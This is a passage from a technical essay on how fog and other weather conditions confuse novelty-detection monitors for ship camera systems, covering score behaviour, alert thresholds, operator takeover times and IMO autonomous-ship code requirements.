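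The familiar images in that comparison came from the same distribution as the training images, so its results give no direct evidence about fog. The method might still help, because fog in the simplified network above shrinks every feature by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Replacing each feature with its rank would then give the same score in fog as in clear air. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which would change the order, so I expect the method to only partly protect the score from fog.

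### How fog can make an image look more familiar

Likelihood scores often move in the opposite direction. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) trained several generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including ships. Generative models learn the distribution of a set of images. The study tested whether each model's score could distinguish ordinary test photographs from versions with synthetic fog at five strengths. None of the images showed a novel object. An AUROC below 50% means that the foggy versions generally scored as more familiar than the clear ones.

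| Score | Lightest fog | 2 | 3 | 4 | Densest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 38.0% | 22.8% | 15.7% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| Typicality | 59.1% | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.8% | 81.5% |
| Variational autoencoder | 31.9% | 16.6% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 56.5% | 70.7% | 81.3% | 89.6% | 95.0% |

The first two rows come from the same model. In the densest fog, its log-likelihood was higher for the foggy photograph in about 93% of pairs, meaning that the foggy photograph counted as the more familiar one.

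Fog can lower −log p(x) by shrinking the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a model predicts each pixel from its neighbour and treats their difference, r, as normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Apart from a constant, each pixel then adds r²/(2s²) to −log p(x). In clear photographs r² averages s², so the average contribution is 0.5. Fog with t = 0.22 multiplies every difference by 0.22, so the average contribution drops to 0.5 × 0.22², or 0.024. Over the 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 greyscale image, −log p(x) falls by about 490. A container in the fog would have to raise it by more than that to score as less familiar than an empty sea on a clear day.

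The model correctly assigns a high probability density to a smooth grey image, even though such images hardly ever occur among the training photographs. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence practically never occurs because there are vastly more sequences with about 60 heads.

The typicality score is meant to correct for this. It uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how steeply it changes as the pixels change. The score did flag fog as unusual, but it failed on random pixel noise, which log-likelihood detected perfectly. The typicality score's AUROC fell from 7.0% to 0.1% as the noise grew stronger.

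The direction also depends on the type of weather. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 67% to 78% with snow, and its AUROC rose from 78% to 97% with spatter, which imitates splashes on a lens. A ship's monitor based on log-likelihood might therefore raise alerts in snow and spray but raise fewer than usual in fog.

Viviers and colleagues combined the two scores by adding how far each lies from its usual value, in either direction. Over all 19 kinds of image damage, the combined score averaged 74.9%, compared with 58.3% for log-likelihood alone. But it did poorly on fog with an older model called Glow, staying between 50% and 54% at all five fog strengths.

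Reconstruction errors can also rise or fall with the weather. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, losing fine detail. A foggy image has less detail to lose, so the copy is closer to the original. In this test the score also included a measure of how unusual the code was, but the combined score still fell steadily as the fog thickened.

A diffusion model makes a copy of the image by adding noise and then removing it. A model trained on clear photographs probably restores some of the detail that fog has hidden, so its copy differs more from the original. Loss of contrast may not be the main cause, because lowering the contrast without adding fog left the same score at about 50%.

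### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas cannot solve the problem, because a network that has only learned to tell known classes apart may lack the necessary information. MSP and energy measure how well the known labels fit, and the distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither kind of score measures whether the image belongs to none of the known classes, which is what a monitor for new objects has to detect.

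Label uncertainty can be high even for a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several things and have more than one valid label. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Fog creates the same kind of doubt, because a fishing boat that appears as a grey smudge could equally be a ferry.

A new object can also get a confident label. A network that separates trucks from cars may label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to have the features that set trucks apart. Similarly, a network could confidently label a container as a cargo ship, because straight steel sides help distinguish cargo ships from fishing boats.

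Distance scores fail when the features leave out what makes the object new. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance scored 53.7%, close to guessing.

They extend the argument to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows something new are

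p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) × p(novel) / p(familiar)

A likelihood score supplies only p(x | familiar), so it reacts to the weather as well as the object. If fog is equally common around familiar and novel objects, its probability appears in both the top and bottom of the first fraction and cancels out. The full ratio would then react only to the object. But computing it requires a model of novel objects, and nobody has a representative collection of objects that a ship has never encountered.

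Several common fixes run into the same difficulty. One is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty, but the disagreement shrinks as the familiar training data grow, even though the number of unknown objects does not. Another is to add an "anything else" class, which in experiments worked only for new objects that resembled the examples in that class. A third is to train a network to be unsure about a set of outliers, which improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on familiar classes in altered images by over 10%.

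The best defence of these scores is that they can be useful even if they measure something other than novelty, provided that the two usually occur together. MSP's 79.8% on carefully chosen new classes is well above guessing. Richer features should also strengthen the link between what the scores measure and novelty. Zhang and colleagues found that features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, were better for detecting new classes than those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every comparison, including the full-spectrum ones.

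Li and colleagues accept that large-scale training helps, but doubt that it is enough. To find out how much information the features contain, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier had an error of just over 5% on the ImageNet-OOD classes. I find that fairly encouraging, since it means most of the information is there. The existing scores did considerably worse with the same features because they had no examples of the novel images to show which features mattered. In tests on four smaller networks, using such examples to select the right features improved Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the best selection for one set of novel images did poorly on others.

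Another view is that a monitor only needs to catch wrong outputs. *ImageNet-OOD* tested this by counting every misclassified image as a target, whether the cause was damage or a new class. On a mixture of damaged photographs and new classes, MSP's AUROC was 80.8% for this task, compared with 55.5% for picking out the new classes. A high MSP score is therefore a reasonable warning that the network is probably wrong, but the crew can't tell from it whether to slow down for fog or steer around a container.

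The argument is weaker for weather than for objects. A ship's designers cannot list every object the ship might encounter, but they know the camera will be used in fog, rain and darkness. They could photograph known vessels in those conditions, measure which features change, and give those features less weight in a distance score. That should reduce false alarms, but also cause the system to miss some objects that differ from known ones mainly in the same features, such as a pale ice floe whose low contrast resembles the effect of haze.

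## How does the confusion cause false alarms and hide obstacles?

Fog can push the scores of familiar boats past the alert threshold. Raising the threshold stops those false alarms, but it may also stop the alert for a real container.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a whole-frame monitor scores one frame a second. In clear weather, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for familiar frames and 3 for frames with a novel object. With the threshold at 1.645, the monitor flags 5% of familiar frames and catches 91% of novel ones.

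Fog then raises the familiar scores by 1.5, for the reasons given in the last section. Their mean is now just below the threshold, so the monitor flags 44% of them, or about 1,590 frames an hour instead of 180.

Suppose a container is in view for one minute of that hour, and fog doesn't change its scores. The monitor flags about 55 of the container's 60 frames in both clear weather and fog. These make up 24% of all flagged frames on a clear day, but only 3% in fog.

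Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so their scores are correlated. The 1,590 flagged frames could therefore form one alarm lasting 27 minutes or hundreds of short ones. A monitor can wait for several flagged frames in a row before it raises an alarm. If frames were independent, requiring three in a row would give a false alarm every 2.3 hours on average in clear weather and every 19 seconds in fog. Correlation would change both figures, because a score that has passed the threshold tends to stay above it for a while.

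### When does a separate threshold for fog help?

Raising the threshold by 1.5, to 3.145, brings the share of familiar frames flagged in fog back to 5%. Whether novel objects are still flagged depends on how fog changes their scores.

| Effect of fog on the novel object's score | Mean score | Novel frames caught | Average wait for three flagged frames in a row | AUROC in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
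| Rises by 1.5, like the familiar scores | 4.5 | 91% | 4 seconds | 98% |
| Stays the same | 3 | 44% | 19 seconds | 86% |
| Falls by 1, because the object fades | 2 | 13% | 9.5 minutes | 64% |

The waiting times are again calculated as if frames were independent. A ship at 10 knots covers almost 3 km in 9.5 minutes, although in practice the object would become clearer as the ship approached.

A separate threshold for each condition therefore helps when the weather moves familiar and novel scores by about the same amount, but it cannot help much when the weather brings the two groups closer together. For the faded object, the old threshold catches 64% of novel frames but flags 44% of familiar ones. The new threshold flags 5% of familiar frames but catches only 13% of novel ones. Any other threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

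The same reasoning applies to scores that fall in fog, as likelihood often does. If familiar and novel scores both fell by 1.5, the original threshold would catch only 44% of novel frames and flag fewer than 0.1% of familiar ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.145 would restore the clear-weather performance. This case is probably more dangerous than many false alarms, because the crew has no reason to suspect a monitor that raises few alarms.

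Developers can set a threshold for fog using only foggy photographs of familiar vessels. But they would then be unable to tell the three rows of the table apart, because the monitor flags 5% of familiar frames in each. To find out whether it catches 91% or 13% of novel objects, they also need foggy images of objects outside the training classes.

The monitor must also switch thresholds as conditions change. If it kept the fog threshold after the weather cleared, it would catch only 44% of novel frames. Even within one frame, a single threshold may not suit every object, because fog that nearly hides a ship 1 km away has little effect on a buoy at 100 m.

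### Objects that never get a useful score

An object-level monitor can only score the boxes that the detector gives it. Detectors discard boxes below a confidence threshold, which developers usually set for the best results on known classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects a standard test of unknown objects. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on road scenes produced no box for 59% of the images in one test set of unfamiliar objects. Earlier papers had therefore calculated AUROC and FPR95 from only about 40% of those images. A variant with training altered to help with unknown objects still produced no box for 54% of the images.

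A detector may also box an object but give it the wrong class. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors located unknown objects more easily when these resembled known classes, but also mistook them for those classes more often. Their results come from roads and everyday photographs, but suggest that a detector at sea might label an unfamiliar workboat as a fishing boat and miss an ice floe.

Detectors can also rely on wakes, which a drifting container or a boat with a failed engine doesn't have. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) describes how such detectors can miss slow or stationary vessels and mistake waves and reflections for vessels. To study the problem, the researchers assembled about 10,000 images and labelled hulls and wakes separately. Many of the images were taken from the air, where wakes are easier to see than from a ship, so the effect may be weaker in ship cameras.

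A segmentation network can miss an object by labelling it as water, or raise a false alarm by labelling water as an obstacle. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (Žust and Kristan, 2022) explains why developers worry more about false alarms. A few wrong pixels on a boat will not cause a collision, but patches of water labelled as obstacles cause "frequent and unnecessary stops". Networks designed for road driving found most obstacles at sea but also reported many false ones. WaSR, a maritime network trained to separate the features of water and obstacles more clearly, halved the false detections.

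That is an improvement, but the argument about a few wrong pixels is weaker for small or distant objects, which may cover only a few pixels. Training that makes a network more likely to label odd-looking patches as water could also make it label a nearly submerged container as water. A monitor that scores only the regions labelled as obstacles would then miss the container.

Filters against sun glitter pose a similar risk. A filter may discard small, bright detections that vanish after a frame or two, but a swimmer who appears only between waves can look much the same. If waves hide the swimmer in half of the frames, a rule requiring three detections in a row takes 14 seconds on average to respond instead of three, again assuming independent frames. Stereo camera checks also carry this risk, and one deleted a real buoy.

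### When an operator blames the weather

The operator who checks the monitor's alerts is the last chance to catch the object. In the foggy hour above, an operator who dismissed every flagged frame as bad weather would be right 97% of the time but would miss the container. This would be hard to call careless, because the alerts give the operator little reason to treat the container's frames differently.

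No published experiment seems to have measured how often operators dismiss a real object in this way. The closest evidence comes from a Japanese simulator study of remote navigation, *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues, 2026), in which participants monitored one or several vessels. The safety of their manoeuvres depended on both their first judgement and whether they revised it as the situation changed. An operator who has decided that the explanation is fog must similarly revise that judgement when a shape starts to emerge.

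A person who checks the image again may still be unable to tell whether an object is there, because glare and fog hide objects from people too. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, describes a crew transfer vessel that hit a low-lying uncrewed boat, which sank immediately. The vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew had not seen the boat. This case involved human lookouts rather than a camera, but an operator checking an alert on a screen could face the same glare.

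### How quickly can a person take over?

On an autonomous ship, a false alarm can also change what the ship does. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The code requires a ship that leaves its operational envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. If the software treats every novelty alert as a departure from that envelope, repeated false alarms could keep the ship in fallback and the operator constantly busy.

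The available evidence suggests people need from tens of seconds to several minutes to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which found that takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For crewed merchant ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025) reports a survey of 47 masters. They estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine of them estimated five minutes, during which a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles.

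In their most stressful emergency calls, the masters recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available. The 9.5-minute wait in the fog example is longer than that available time. These figures are recollections from a small group. Operators on shore usually sit near their controls, so they may respond faster than a master coming from a cabin, but they may also know less at first about the ship's surroundings.

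The survey also asked what had helped. In 37 of the most stressful calls, the masters rated the handover by the officer on watch as effective in 27, but the bridge's automatic messages and alarms in only 18. They rated the automatic messages as ineffective in 11. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a person taking over an autonomous ship would at first have only those messages to rely on. An alert reading "unfamiliar input" would probably help even less, since the person wouldn't know from it whether to look for an object.

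Supervising more ships makes the task harder. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 gamers and navigators supervised one or three simulated vessels and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant intervened once after the automation had detected the problem and once when they had to detect it themselves. Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds than with 60, and without a decision support system. Monitoring passively for 30 minutes rather than five made them more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. A watch at sea lasts for hours, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about attention late in a shift.

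More recent work is somewhat more encouraging, but it does not test takeovers from a confused camera system. In Murai's *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (2026), an experienced captain monitored four vessels from replayed data. The captain's mental workload stayed stable, and gaze varied with how congested the waters were. Replayed ships cannot respond to commands, so the experiment could not test intervention. In February 2026, one shore technician in Norway began a trial supervising three working vessels with bridge crews still aboard, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

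### What is known about nuisance alerts?

Makers of camera lookout systems do not appear to publish false-alarm rates, either overall or for particular weather. In *Nautitech, Sea.AI GmbH Adding Machine Vision Safety Features to Seafaring Sailboats*, a representative of the maker SEA.AI told Vision Systems Design that its system locates objects well but that the company is still working on classifying them. The system may therefore alert a skipper to seagulls. Because seagulls are real objects, an ordinary detection test might count such an alert as a success, even though the skipper would call it a nuisance.

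Another maker, Orca AI, says its product filters out non-threats, but Ifrah's article for the company, *Lloyd's Register data shows alarm overload has crossed from nuisance to safety* (2026), gives no rate for this. *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the shipping company Seaspan extended Orca AI's system to 100 ships and refers to real-world test data showing safety benefits, but it gives no false-alarm figures either.

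Figures do exist for systems that detect people falling overboard. Their task is narrower than a lookout's because it involves one known kind of event close to the ship. The standard for these systems, ISO 21195, requires fewer than one false alarm a day. The following results all come from vendors or press coverage of their trials.

| System | Trial | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
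| MARSS MOBtronic | More than 90 days in the Mediterranean | 0.45 a day | 100% of more than 100 test launches |
| Zelim ZOE | 90 days, including winter months | "Considerably lower" than the limit, or one a day | 97% |

The MARSS figures appear in COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system*, which attributes the false alarms mainly to birds, cleaning and other work on the ship. The article does not name the sensors, so the result may not reflect cameras alone. Reports of Zelim's false-alarm rate conflict. In Cruise Industry News' *Zelim's Man Overboard Detection System Becomes ISO-Certified* (2026), the company says its rate is well below the limit but gives no number, whereas New Atlas reports one false alarm a day from the certification trial.

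These certificates also cover only a specified range of environmental conditions. According to ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), performance may degrade outside that range, and the loss cannot currently be quantified. In the worked example, a threshold of 2.0 and a rule of three flagged frames in a row would give about one false alarm every 24 hours in clear weather, if frames were independent. After fog raised the familiar scores by 1.5, the same monitor would give one about every 48 seconds.

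Any new alerts would also reach crews who already hear too many. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels, covering ship alarms in general rather than cameras. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, and that crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. Ifrah describes a 2024 collision involving the tanker Hafnia Nile. Someone had silenced the collision alarms after port operations, and nobody noticed that ships were getting dangerously close to each other.

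Too many alarms may not be the only reason people avoid them. After the cargo ship Solong hit an anchored tanker in March 2025, British accident investigators observed that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble (Bensalhia, 2025, *Human watchkeepers under microscope*). Lloyd's Register did cut the number of alarms by almost half in a six-month pilot on one cruise ship, mainly through ordinary engineering work rather than new technology.

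## Can conditions be measured from the whole frame?

Fog, darkness and heavy rain change most of the pixels in a frame, so software can often detect them without finding any objects. Researchers disagree about what a monitor should do with that information.

### What should a monitor report?

One position is that a monitor should treat bad weather as familiar and raise no alarm about it. Yang, Zhou and Liu built this into their full-spectrum tests, which counted known objects in altered conditions as familiar. The best argument for this position is that fog is normal at sea and a crew can see it from the bridge, so another alarm adds to a load that is already too heavy. If a camera system fails in ordinary bad weather, it needs better training more than a warning. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the adopted version of the draft mentioned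 in the last section, lends this some support by calling for systems that work effectively in adverse conditions and for alert management that can keep the number of alerts low. But detectors do get worse in fog, and an uncrewed ship has nobody on the bridge to see it.

Ferreira and colleagues would rather have an alert whenever the detector is likely to be wrong, whatever the cause, partly because detectors also make errors in familiar conditions. When they wrote their survey, the best detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, had a mean average precision of only about 63%. A monitor that flags only unfamiliar images would miss many of those errors. They still want developers to test a monitor against each cause of error separately, because it may catch errors from some causes much better than from others.

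A third approach measures both shifts with one score. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, argue for it because nobody can list every possible change in advance. A monitor trained to recognise fog, rain and darkness might miss smoke or a failing sensor. A model of the training images alone needs no examples of any shift and no access to the detector's internals, which the manufacturer may keep secret.

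Separate outputs for conditions and objects would give each side most of what it wants. The condition output could be a status display, which would add no alarms on the bridge, and it could also show how much worse the detector is likely to perform. A general novelty score could remain as a backstop for changes that neither output was designed to catch. This would mean building and testing a second monitor, but the crew would know whether to slow down or to look for something in the water.

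### A batch test on fishing-vessel video

Some direct maritime evidence comes from a short workshop paper of January 2023. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, in *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, used Njord, a collection of surveillance video from commercial fishing. They set aside the foggy, dark and otherwise difficult footage, then divided the rest into training and validation sets. YOLOv5 detectors of all four sizes lost accuracy on the difficult footage. The researchers then tried to detect the change in conditions without using any labels, in four steps:

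1. A variational autoencoder compresses each frame into a short code.
2. Principal component analysis reduces each code to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation between frames as possible.
3. For each batch of new frames, the software finds the nearest neighbours among the training frames, as measured by these two numbers.
4. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the batch with those neighbours. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, the software flags the batch as shifted.

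An existing method compared the batch with the whole training set and could not tell ordinary footage from difficult footage. Successive video frames look so alike that a short stretch of video covers only a small part of the range seen in training, so it differs from the full training set even in good weather. Comparing the batch with its nearest neighbours instead tests whether it resembles any part of the training set.

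The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the cumulative curve F(x), the share of frames whose value is at or below x. Its statistic is the largest gap between the curves for the two groups:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The researchers flagged a batch at p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, so with two dimensions each test must reach p < 0.025. The test can detect only large changes in small batches, because with n independent frames in each group, the gap must be about 1.48 × √(2/n), or 0.21 for 100 frames and 0.094 for 500.

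The table shows the results over 1,000 random batches of each size. The last row gives the results for the test set from the workshop's competition, on which the detectors lost less accuracy than on the difficult footage.

| Frames in batch | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation batches passed | 99.9% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 89.0% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
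| Foggy and dark batches flagged | 5.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Organisers' test batches flagged | 0% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 43.9% | 86.7% | 99.9% |

With 100 frames, the method recognised the foggy and dark set as shifted only 5% of the time. With 500, it almost always did, but it almost never detected the milder shift, even though that shift had already harmed the detectors. It also flagged 11% of ordinary batches at 500 frames. The significance level should have limited false alarms to about 5%, but the actual rate ranged from 0.1% to 16%. The method chooses neighbours that resemble the batch, which breaks the test's usual assumptions, so developers would have to measure the false-alarm rate on their own video.

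At one frame a second, 500 frames take over eight minutes to collect. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that a shift may end before the software has enough frames. A rolling window, which drops the oldest frame when a new one arrives, would shorten the wait. The results suggest that fog and darkness usually produced a gap between 0.094 and 0.21, so roughly half the window or more would have to be foggy before the test raised an alert. That would take about four minutes, during which a ship at 10 knots covers 1.2 km. The study drew its batches at random from the whole set, but a real window would contain consecutive frames, so the study's figures may not apply to live video.

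Fog and darkness generally last long enough for such a test to detect, but an obstacle may not. A container in view for 20 seconds, for example, appears in 4% of a 500-frame window, so it can move the cumulative curve by at most 0.04. That is less than half the gap needed for an alert, so the container alone cannot trigger the test, however strange it looks. This is an advantage in a condition monitor, because an alert is then good evidence of a lasting change in the scene, but the system needs a separate way to detect the container.

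### Scoring single frames with a foundation model

Keser and colleagues built a road-driving monitor that scores each frame as it arrives. It uses a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of images, to turn the frame into a list of features. They kept this network fixed and modelled how the features were distributed over the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

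They compared five ways of doing this. The simplest measured how closely a frame's features matched the average of the training features. The most successful was a normalising flow, an invertible network g that warps the features f so that they follow a standard normal distribution N. The density of a new frame is then

p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for how much the warping stretches or squeezes the space around f. A low density means an unfamiliar frame. Before computing it, the monitor needs a foundation model whose features respond to the changes that matter. The best one came from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, although the monitor used only its image features.

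The table gives results for one version of that network with a normalising flow. Keser and colleagues use the reversed form of FPR95, so the figures are the share of shifted images that the monitor wrongly passes when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Test images | What changed | Shifted images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | Objects | 16% |
| Objects painted into Cityscapes images | Objects | 2% |
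| Light synthetic fog | Conditions | 36% |
| Dense synthetic fog | Conditions | 0% |
| Real rain | Conditions | 35% |
| Real snow | Conditions | 4% |
| Indian roads | Both | 0% |

These are strong results for a monitor trained without any examples of a shift. The energy score of an ordinary segmentation network had an AUROC of about 50% on both the real hazards and the dense fog, no better than guessing. However, the researchers picked the best combination using the same tests, which probably inflates its results a little. Painting in the objects may also have left traces that the monitor could detect.

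The threshold that catches 84% of the road hazards also flags every image with dense fog, which is a problem for a ship. None of the images of Indian roads passed as familiar, so off a new coast a monitor of this kind might raise an alert on every frame until the ship returned to waters like those in its training images.

The score was still informative for those Indian images. When Keser and colleagues ranked them by density and kept only the most familiar quarter, a segmentation network's mean intersection over union rose from 43.6 to 49.4. This supports the idea that one score can warn of likely errors, but the gain was under six points and came from discarding three quarters of the images, which a ship's lookout cannot do.

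GradNorm, an older score in the same comparison, may be a better starting point for measuring conditions alone. It uses the gradients inside the segmentation network, which show how strongly the network's output would respond to changes in its weights. Its AUROC was 98% for dense fog and 99% for synthetic rain, but only 45% for the painted objects, so it responded to changes across the whole image and barely to a new object within it. It does not cleanly separate conditions from objects, though, because it reached 80% on the real hazards, perhaps because those photographs also differ from Cityscapes in other ways.

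### Identifying which kind of shift has occurred

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a list of measurements. They prove that when many different images share the same score, two different collections of unfamiliar images can have exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar images. No threshold on that score can then tell the collections apart. The proof does not show that images of foggy boats and drifting containers form such a pair, but in their experiments the scores of different kinds of shift overlapped heavily.

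Their method, called DISC, starts with a diffusion model trained on familiar images. It adds noise to an image x at several strengths σ and has the model estimate the clean image each time. It then compares the noisy image, x_σ, with the model's estimate, D_σ(x_σ), using several measures d:

s(x) = all the values of d(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ)), over every measure and every σ

The measures compare individual pixels, local structure, texture, fine detail and the features of another network. With 10 noise levels and six measures, for example, each image would get 60 numbers. Different shifts can leave different patterns in these numbers. Flipping an image or blacking out part of it mainly affected the measure of structure, while using images from another collection had more effect on the measure of the network's features.

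In one experiment, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10. The five shifts were small deliberate distortions meant to fool a classifier, mirror images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, photographs of butterflies, and handwritten digits. A second experiment used ImageNet with five other shifts, including synthetic damage and new classes. The researchers trained a small classifier on labelled examples to identify the kind of shift from the measurements. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and the AUROC for detecting only that an image was unfamiliar.

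| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-10: detect | CIFAR-10: identify | ImageNet: detect | ImageNet: identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82% | 43% | 51% | 23% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84% | 50% | 64% | 19% |
| All the ordinary scores together | – | 71% | – | 34% |
| DISC | 83% | 71% | 74% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, combining the ordinary scores worked as well as DISC. Much of the improvement evidently came from having several numbers instead of one. A ship's system could do the same with little extra computation by combining scores it already computes. On the larger and more varied ImageNet photographs, DISC's diffusion measurements were clearly better.

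The accuracy figures do not directly measure how well DISC separates conditions from objects. The classifier had to name the particular collection or distortion, so confusing two types of distortion counted as an error, while recognising digits by their plain backgrounds counted as a success. Each test collection was also treated as a single kind of shift, so the results do not show how the method would handle a new object in changed conditions, such as a container in fog.

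Labelled examples are easier to get for weather than for objects, because developers can photograph known vessels in bad weather. Without labels, automatic grouping of the measurements matched the right shift only 51% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

DISC also needs several passes through a diffusion model for each image, so Jaziri and colleagues compare its computing load to that of running several networks together. This load may matter less for measuring conditions than for detecting obstacles. Fog usually changes slowly, so a ship could run DISC once a minute to track it and use a faster monitor to check every frame for objects.

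### How can a ship use the estimate?

The simplest use of the condition monitor is to choose the object monitor's threshold. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this helps only if fog moves familiar and novel scores by similar amounts. The condition monitor needs only to sort frames into a few categories, such as clear, foggy and dark. But if it mistakes a clear day for a foggy one, the fog threshold could make the object monitor miss a container.

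An estimate of visibility would let the system lower its stated detection range as well. In the fog example used earlier, the hull differs from the fog by 0.6 × t, where t = exp(−3d/V) at distance d and visibility V. Suppose tests show that the detector needs a difference of at least 0.1. Then t must be at least 1/6, which gives

d ≤ V × ln(6) / 3 ≈ 0.6 V

The system's stated detection range for such a hull should therefore be 1.2 km when visibility is 2 km, and 600 m when it is 1 km. A ship at 10 knots covers 600 m in just under two minutes, less than the 2.9 minutes that the masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues estimated for an emergency takeover. From the stated range, an operator would know to slow down before any object appeared, a warning that a novelty alert cannot give. A smaller or paler object would need its own, shorter range.

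Neither the Njord test nor a density score gives visibility in kilometres. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest using their test's p-values to estimate how severe a shift is, and checking how well those values track the detector's loss of accuracy. To state a visibility range, developers would also need images paired with measured visibility and objects at known distances.

The most serious use of a condition monitor is to declare that the system has left its operational design domain (ODD). A novelty score alone is a poor basis for this, because unfamiliar images and conditions outside the ODD are different things. In Hodge and colleagues' example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it even if the training images hardly ever showed one. At sea, light snow might be within the ODD but absent from the training set,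 so a novelty score would wrongly indicate that the system had left it. Conversely, if developers include photographs of dense fog in training but set a minimum visibility of 1 km for operation, the score may stay low when visibility falls below that limit. The condition monitor should therefore estimate the same quantities that define the ODD, such as visibility, light level and wave height.

### What does the IMO code require?

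IMO's committee on maritime safety has adopted a code for autonomous ships. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships covered by the main international safety convention. Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, the next step is to re-establish a working group on the code in December 2026.

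In the adopted text, IMO expects an autonomous or remotely operated system to stay inside its ODD and to detect when it is outside. The design documents should describe the external conditions in which the system can operate, such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The provision on detection does not specify a method, response time or error rate, so a camera's developers and the authority approving the ship would have to agree on these.

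The code also distinguishes the ODD of a single system from the operational envelope of the whole ship. If fog takes the cameras outside their ODD but the ship can still operate safely with its other equipment, IMO treats this as a degraded state. The ship must enter a predefined fallback state only when it leaves its envelope. A condition monitor could therefore report that the cameras have become unreliable without stopping the ship each time.

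The code's examples of alerts include a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD. Detecting that a limit is near requires a measurement that changes gradually, such as visibility. A test that only classifies the last eight minutes as normal or shifted would probably give the warning too late.

MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) describes a plan to add camera recognition to a navigation system designed in line with the code. The announcement lists what the cameras can identify, including vessels, buoys, floating debris and people in the water, but gives no limits on visibility or light.

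The code's principles for alerts fit well with reporting conditions and objects separately. Where practicable, each situation should produce no more than one alert, which should help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action. Fog and a drifting container are two situations with different consequences. On a clear day, the container would not take the cameras outside their ODD, so a monitor that checks only for departures from the ODD would not report it.

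## Can an object be judged against the sea around it?

To find a drifting container, software has to compare small patches of the image with a reference. Training photographs are a poor reference in fog, because every patch then differs from them. Some methods instead compare each patch with the rest of the same frame. Fog or dusk changes both the patch and the rest of the frame, so part of its effect cancels out.

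### How the weather cancels

Take the hull from the earlier fog example, with a brightness of 0.2, and the water beside it, with a brightness of 0.3. Both are 1 km away. Koschmieder's law adds the same fog term, A(1 − t), to each, so it disappears from the difference between them:

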